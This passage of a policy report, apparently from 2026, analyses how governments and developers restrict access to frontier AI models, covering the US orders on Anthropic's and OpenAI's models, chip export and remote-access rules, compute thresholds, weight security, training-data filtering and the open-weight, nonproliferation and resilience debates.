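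The government has also not explained why it singled out Anthropic. While the order was in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, as Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted. Some observers suspected a motive unrelated to the bypass, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought the government was acting on a sincere if extreme view of national security, and the published documents do not establish which explanation is correct.

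### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in late June. According to Quartz, both the company and the administration considered it about as capable as Mythos 5. This time, the government made a request instead of issuing an order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to only about 20 partners on 26 June. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

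OpenAI complied but objected. It had expected to release the model in stages, but not with so few partners or with the government approving each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to leading models would undercut the government's strategy of beating other countries through innovation.

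OpenAI released the product to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. The restriction followed a request and lasted about two-thirds as long as the one Fable 5's users faced under a legal order. But ordinary customers lost less, because OpenAI delayed a product they had never used, while Anthropic had to withdraw one they already relied on. The delay gave the government time for more tests, but neither OpenAI nor the government has shown that the tests found a problem that justified the delay.

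### Whether the government approves models

Accounts of the government's role differed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. OpenAI's public statement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

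A week later, a White House official denied that OpenAI had received approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing of AI models before release.

Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration was now deciding which organisations could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which says the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak need approval through a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House again called participation voluntary.

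Both accounts may be accurate in a narrow sense. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, so it did not need the government's permission. But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced a competitor's product off the market. A company in that position has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request, and outsiders cannot tell from its agreement what would have happened if it had refused.

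### The unpublished review framework

The June executive order was meant to replace such case-by-case bargaining with a regular procedure. It gave agencies 60 days to design secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs electronic spying for the United States, decides which models are capable enough to be covered, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). A developer that takes part can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before distributing it more widely. The government can also help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

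The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Two days after that report, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said that open-weight models would be exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models from US companies. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American review would have little influence over Chinese developers, who make several of the best open-weight models.

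If the reports are right, the review covers closed models, which a company can still correct or switch off after release, but exempts open-weight models, which it cannot. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones at any given time, which may be the reason for the exemption. But they have recently caught up within months, so the exemption may soon include models that would have needed a review if they had been closed.

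The arrangement is hard to judge because the framework is secret. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and a coalition from both left and right called for its publication that month. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework to companies. Large companies could therefore prepare for rules that smaller competitors had not read.

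Anthropic has moved from hand-picking participants, as it did for Glasswing, towards taking applications. Security teams and life scientists can apply through verification programmes for Claude Mythos 5.2, which appeared in November 2026 and is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Security teams can also apply for fuller cyber abilities in cheaper models such as Claude Opus 5.5. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 per cent of a set of known software flaws, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had recently restricted to a few vetted organisations. Opus 5.5 is sold to ordinary customers, but its safeguards limit their use of this ability.

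### Withdrawing access after release

| Model | Restriction | How long it lasted | How it ended or widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI withheld the full weights | Almost 9 months | Outsiders trained an equivalent, and OpenAI later released the original |
| LLaMA | Meta gave the weights to approved researchers | 1 week | Someone published the files |
| Mythos models | Anthropic chooses who can use them | Since April 2026 | Anthropic admitted more organisations |
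| Fable 5 | The government required licences for foreigners, and Anthropic shut out everyone | Nearly 3 weeks | The government withdrew the order |
| GPT-5.6 | The government asked OpenAI to start with a few partners | 13 days | OpenAI released the model |

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because every request went through systems it controlled. Meta could not switch off LLaMA in this way. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order three days later would not have stopped anyone who had already downloaded them from using the model.

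Shutting off a hosted model also has limits, because it stops new requests but does not retrieve output that users have already saved. Anthropic's Fable 5 was open to the public for more than three days before the order, long enough for users to save code it had written, lists of flaws it had found or answers for training another model.

The order in which the models returned suggests that a company can be selective about access when it knows who its customers are. Mythos 5 went back to named organisations on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic knew who its Mythos customers were because it had chosen them, so it could carry out an instruction to admit some and exclude others. It did not have comparable information about the people using Fable 5.

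If Anthropic had collected proof of nationality from all its customers in advance, Americans could have kept Fable 5 in June. But every user would have had to hand over identity documents, and a foreign user could still have borrowed or bought an American's account. Even a perfect check would have applied only to Anthropic's service. A foreign national who had lost Fable 5 could still use GPT-5.5 or download an open-weight model on the evening of 12 June.

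## Where access can be controlled

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic restricted models they had already trained. A government can act earlier by controlling the chips needed for training. Such controls affect more developers, including those who would publish their weights, but they also hinder the training of harmless models, which uses the same chips. Another approach is to accept that capabilities will spread and strengthen defences before they do.

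### Chips and data centres

Parallel training lets a developer use tens of thousands of chips on one run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-5, would take about 32,000 H100s three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Few companies can make such chips, and a data centre full of them needs cooling equipment that is visible from space. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022, mainly to hold back Chinese developers.

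*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn about such a site. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Three of the buildings appeared to be running, with about as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that computing capacity.

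In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put China's total data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts and that of the United States at 56. Their firm sells such data, and the totals include data centres that do no AI work. Chip production is a better measure of AI capacity. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as NVIDIA in 2026, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of NVIDIA's B300. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China.

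The controls seem to have slowed China's chip industry, but they cannot keep Chinese developers below a fixed level of ability. If Huawei's chips reached 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger alone could complete 10²⁶ FLOPs in about five weeks.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies have also rented NVIDIA chips in other countries. A US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless they are for a US company that meets reporting requirements.

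*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in a year and would need more than seven months for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough for a large run at competitive speed.

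Early signs suggest the rule matters. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Moonshot AI got most of its access to NVIDIA chips through data centres outside China, and that these were vital for training Kimi K3. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect will not be visible before 2027.

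The rule also harms countries it does not target. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expects it to reduce demand for AI computing in South-East Asian data centres, according to iNews24 (2026). An August article in Just Security argues more broadly that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread innovation around the world. Supporters can reply that the extra time is valuable. But the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has warned that open models could undercut the purpose of chip controls, because foreign developers can learn from models that others paid to train.

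### Compute thresholds

Some laws place extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

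Lawmakers base thresholds on the amount of computation used in training because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while nobody can reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

However, computation is becoming a worse guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above the European threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which has about the same general ability, is below both thresholds. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOPs will take 10²⁵ about two years later. Distillation can shorten this delay further, since the follower's FLOP count leaves out most of the computation that went into the teacher model.

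A threshold can still serve as an early warning, because the first model to reach a new ability usually needs more computation than later models with the same ability. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model about as capable as those above it. Lowering the threshold each year would be a poor substitute for these designations, because a lower threshold would cover more and more harmless models.

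### Training across distant sites

In ordinary data parallelism, all copies of a model exchange gradients after every batch, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for hundreds of updates. The sites then average their changes to the weights, apply the result to a shared model and continue training from it. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and produced a model about as good as one trained in the ordinary way.

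MAI-Base-1, for example, has 962 billion weights, which take up 1.9 terabytes at two bytes each. Sending them over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about two and a half minutes. Microsoft's chips updated the model every 7.4 seconds, so sending all the weights after every update would take about 20 times as long as the training itself. Sending them once every 500 updates, or about once an hour, would add only 4 per cent to the training time.

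The calculation ignores any loss of quality from letting copies of the model diverge, which could be greater in a large model. INTELLECT-1, the first model with 10 billion weights trained this way, appeared in 2024. The company Prime Intellect trained it on a trillion tokens with up to 112 H100s on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-5.

Distributed training makes a large run harder to spot from space, but it does not reduce the number of chips the run needs, so controls on chip sales still work. Limits on each data centre are easier to get around. The November rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Data centres that exchange weights once an hour may or may not meet that description.

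### Identity checks and limits on hosted models

A company that hosts a model can verify its customers, give trusted groups more help than the public, monitor requests and close accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI already do all of this for cybersecurity. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those who train large models. Identity checks allow finer control than a general shutdown, as in June 2026, when named organisations regained access to Mythos 5 early.

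Monitoring is harder to do well because misuse is rare. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of these but also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100 million conversations, it will flag 990 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. If employees read them all, about 99 per cent of what they read will be the private conversations of innocent people. If the company blocks them automatically, it will refuse about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one. Automatic checks can reduce the number of conversations that people need to read, and closely monitoring only the most permissive versions of a model affects far fewer users.

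Identity checks do not reveal who uses an account later, so illegal resellers can get around them. A developer can look for accounts used from an unusual number of locations or for unrelated tasks, and can hold an organisation responsible for what its employees do. These measures make resale riskier and more expensive, though a careful reseller with a few customers may go unnoticed.

Access that depends on approval is also likely to be uneven between countries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, argued in February that many countries are building their own AI partly because they fear the United States will change the rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. The June directive on Anthropic's models then gave them a concrete example. Cody (2026) says in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the directive's reversal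 showed how hard it is to sustain a restriction while comparable models are available elsewhere.

Developers can also try to limit distillation. According to Parekh's summary, Anthropic and OpenAI became much stricter in September 2026. Chinese researchers said that the companies' newest models gave weaker answers to suspicious accounts and put a statistical fingerprint into their text. A student model trained on that text might pick up the fingerprint, which would help to prove copying but not prevent it. Weaker answers deter copying more, but they also harm honest customers whom the system wrongly suspects.

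In October, DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated that the gap between the best US and Chinese models, then three to six months, could widen to about nine months if distillation became impossible. This is an internal guess reported at third hand, though it comes from people with direct experience of catching up. Distillation is unlikely to be prevented completely, because it can work with few answers, and collecting them is hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

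### Protecting and filtering weights

Good security can prevent the theft of a closed model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of protection. These range from security that should stop amateurs to security that should withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

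One promising measure is to limit how fast a data centre can send out data, since a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. A limit of one megabyte per second allows roughly 200,000 tokens of text per second, but copying the 1.9 terabytes of MAI-Base-1 would take 22 days, giving the developer time to notice. A busier service needs a higher limit, and a thief could compress the weights, so copying may take less time in practice. Security also doesn't restrict access to models that developers publish on purpose.

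A developer could test a model before deciding how much of it to release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer might first offer a model as a hosted service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if no serious problems turn up. The drawback is that outside researchers and companies have to wait. Tiered release also works only if developers take part, and a developer that expects a competitor to publish a similar model next month has little reason to hold back.

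Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge before release. Safeguards added at the end of training are easy to remove from an open-weight model, because the knowledge is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data. Their models, with 6.9 billion weights, did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They remained bad at questions about biological threats even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, but they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

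Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity. Few users need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, and much of that knowledge comes from a small body of specialised literature. But repairing programs requires knowledge of how they fail, so removing information about software flaws would make a model worse at both programming and defending against attacks.

### The case for open weights

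In July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on (Microsoft, 2026). Both groups have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open-weight model, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones.

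The argument about competition has some support. Three providers handle about 88 per cent of US companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

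Open weights also help people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phones without a signal. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model, which they cannot do through a programming interface, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to anyone else.

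Governments value the independence that open weights give them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 build wholly or partly on existing open weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines how restrictions could affect such projects.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the European think tank CFG warns that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving away the weights and selling the services around them, and compares it to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. Depending on open weights seems less risky than depending on a hosted model, because nobody can switch off a downloaded file. A country could still lose access to newer versions, and the weights may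 contain flaws or biases that are hard to find.

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. This argument is strongest for a model that is clearly more capable than any other open-weight model. If similar weights are already public, withholding another set protects very little.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or else it will leave the field to China. Better American models could win over ordinary companies, which mostly want reliable, cheap models. They would do less to stop attackers, who can keep using the least restricted model they can find.

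### Bans and the law

Washington debated banning open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether such a ban could be implemented. A government could forbid domestic companies to publish or host certain weights, and most businesses would obey. But it could not make foreign developers comply, and people could still exchange files privately, as they did with LLaMA. A ban would probably reduce legitimate use more than criminal use.

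Export law is an awkward way to control access to models. US rules generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for the weights of some very large models, but it left out published weights, and the government never enforced it. The November 2026 chip rule removes the classification. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one, because a developer that is behind still needs them to train the next model.

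Any American licence requirement for publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code was speech and that the rules unlawfully restrained it. The court later withdrew the opinion to reconsider the case, and the government relaxed the rules. A second appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

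Weights differ from source code because no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them, so a court might see them as part of a machine rather than as expression. But researchers publish weights to share their findings, much as they publish data. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are expression, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required quick decisions, prompt review by a judge and a burden of proof on the government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the government's current review of closed models de facto licensing. The rules of that review are secret, so it is hard to check against such standards.

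### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model reaching a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. She argues that society should treat the first model as a warning and use the buffer to prepare, instead of trying indefinitely to stop the capability from spreading.

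Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the slowest step. Suppose open-weight models lag by six months, and defenders need two months to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit. Users then have four months to install the fixes before open-weight models catch up. A hospital that takes a year to update its systems would still be exposed for eight months. Releasing the model to defenders a month earlier would shorten that exposure by only a month, while automatic updates could eliminate it.

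Events in 2026 support this concern. The buffer for building exploits lasted only about four months, from Mythos Preview in April to GLM-5.3 in August. Yet the autumn attacks in Britain relied on familiar weaknesses, so those victims might not have used a longer buffer either.

Many defences against biological attacks, such as better ventilation, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccine production, need money and years of preparation. One quicker measure is to have companies that make DNA to order check each sequence and customer. This helps whether the attacker used an open or a closed model, because an attacker with good instructions still needs the DNA. It works only if nearly all suppliers take part and people cannot easily make the same DNA on their own equipment.

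### Nonproliferation and resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from people who cannot be deterred, even if major powers have them. They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whose ingredients governments have kept from most terrorists. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips as they track fissile material, developers would protect their models' weights against theft, and hosted models would have safeguards and customer checks.

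Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology". They doubt that nonproliferation can last, because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling and every capable developer would have to comply. Trying to enforce it would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and leave everyone dependent on the same few models and safeguards. They would put most defences where the harm occurs. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can see that the same message went to 10,000 strangers.

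The nuclear comparison is reasonable for chips, which are physical, scarce and hard to make. It fits weights poorly, because copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. But resilience has a weakness too, since it assumes that society can survive the early failures and learn from them. Three disagreements largely determine which approach is better:

| Question | Favours nonproliferation | Favours resilience |
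|---|---|---|
| How long can controls delay the spread? | Years, or months at a critical time | A few months at best |
| Can defenders use the delay? | Only over many years, so denial has to last | Yes, if they start at once |
| How bad is the worst likely misuse? | A single attack could kill millions | Attacks are damaging, but society can recover |

On the first question, the measured lags are a few months, which favours resilience, although the new limits on chips and distillation might lengthen them. On the second, defenders' results are mixed, since large software companies fixed record numbers of flaws in 2026 while many smaller organisations neglected routine precautions.

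The third matters most and has the least evidence. Suppose wide access to a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Delaying access by six months would save 500 lives on average, which could justify a considerable loss of convenience. If the worst realistic attack would kill ten people, the same delay would save almost nobody. Nobody has measured the probabilities or the death toll, so people who agree about everything else can still reach opposite conclusions.

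Whether to deny access or build resilience may also depend on the field. For cyberattacks, the wait for defences is short, the same skill serves attack and defence, and most victims can recover, so the case for resilience is fairly strong. For biological weapons, defences take longer and one successful attack could be catastrophic, so the case for denial is stronger. Filtering specialised texts out of an open-weight model or screening DNA orders also affects few people, whereas withholding every model that is good at finding software flaws would deprive millions of programmers of a useful tool.
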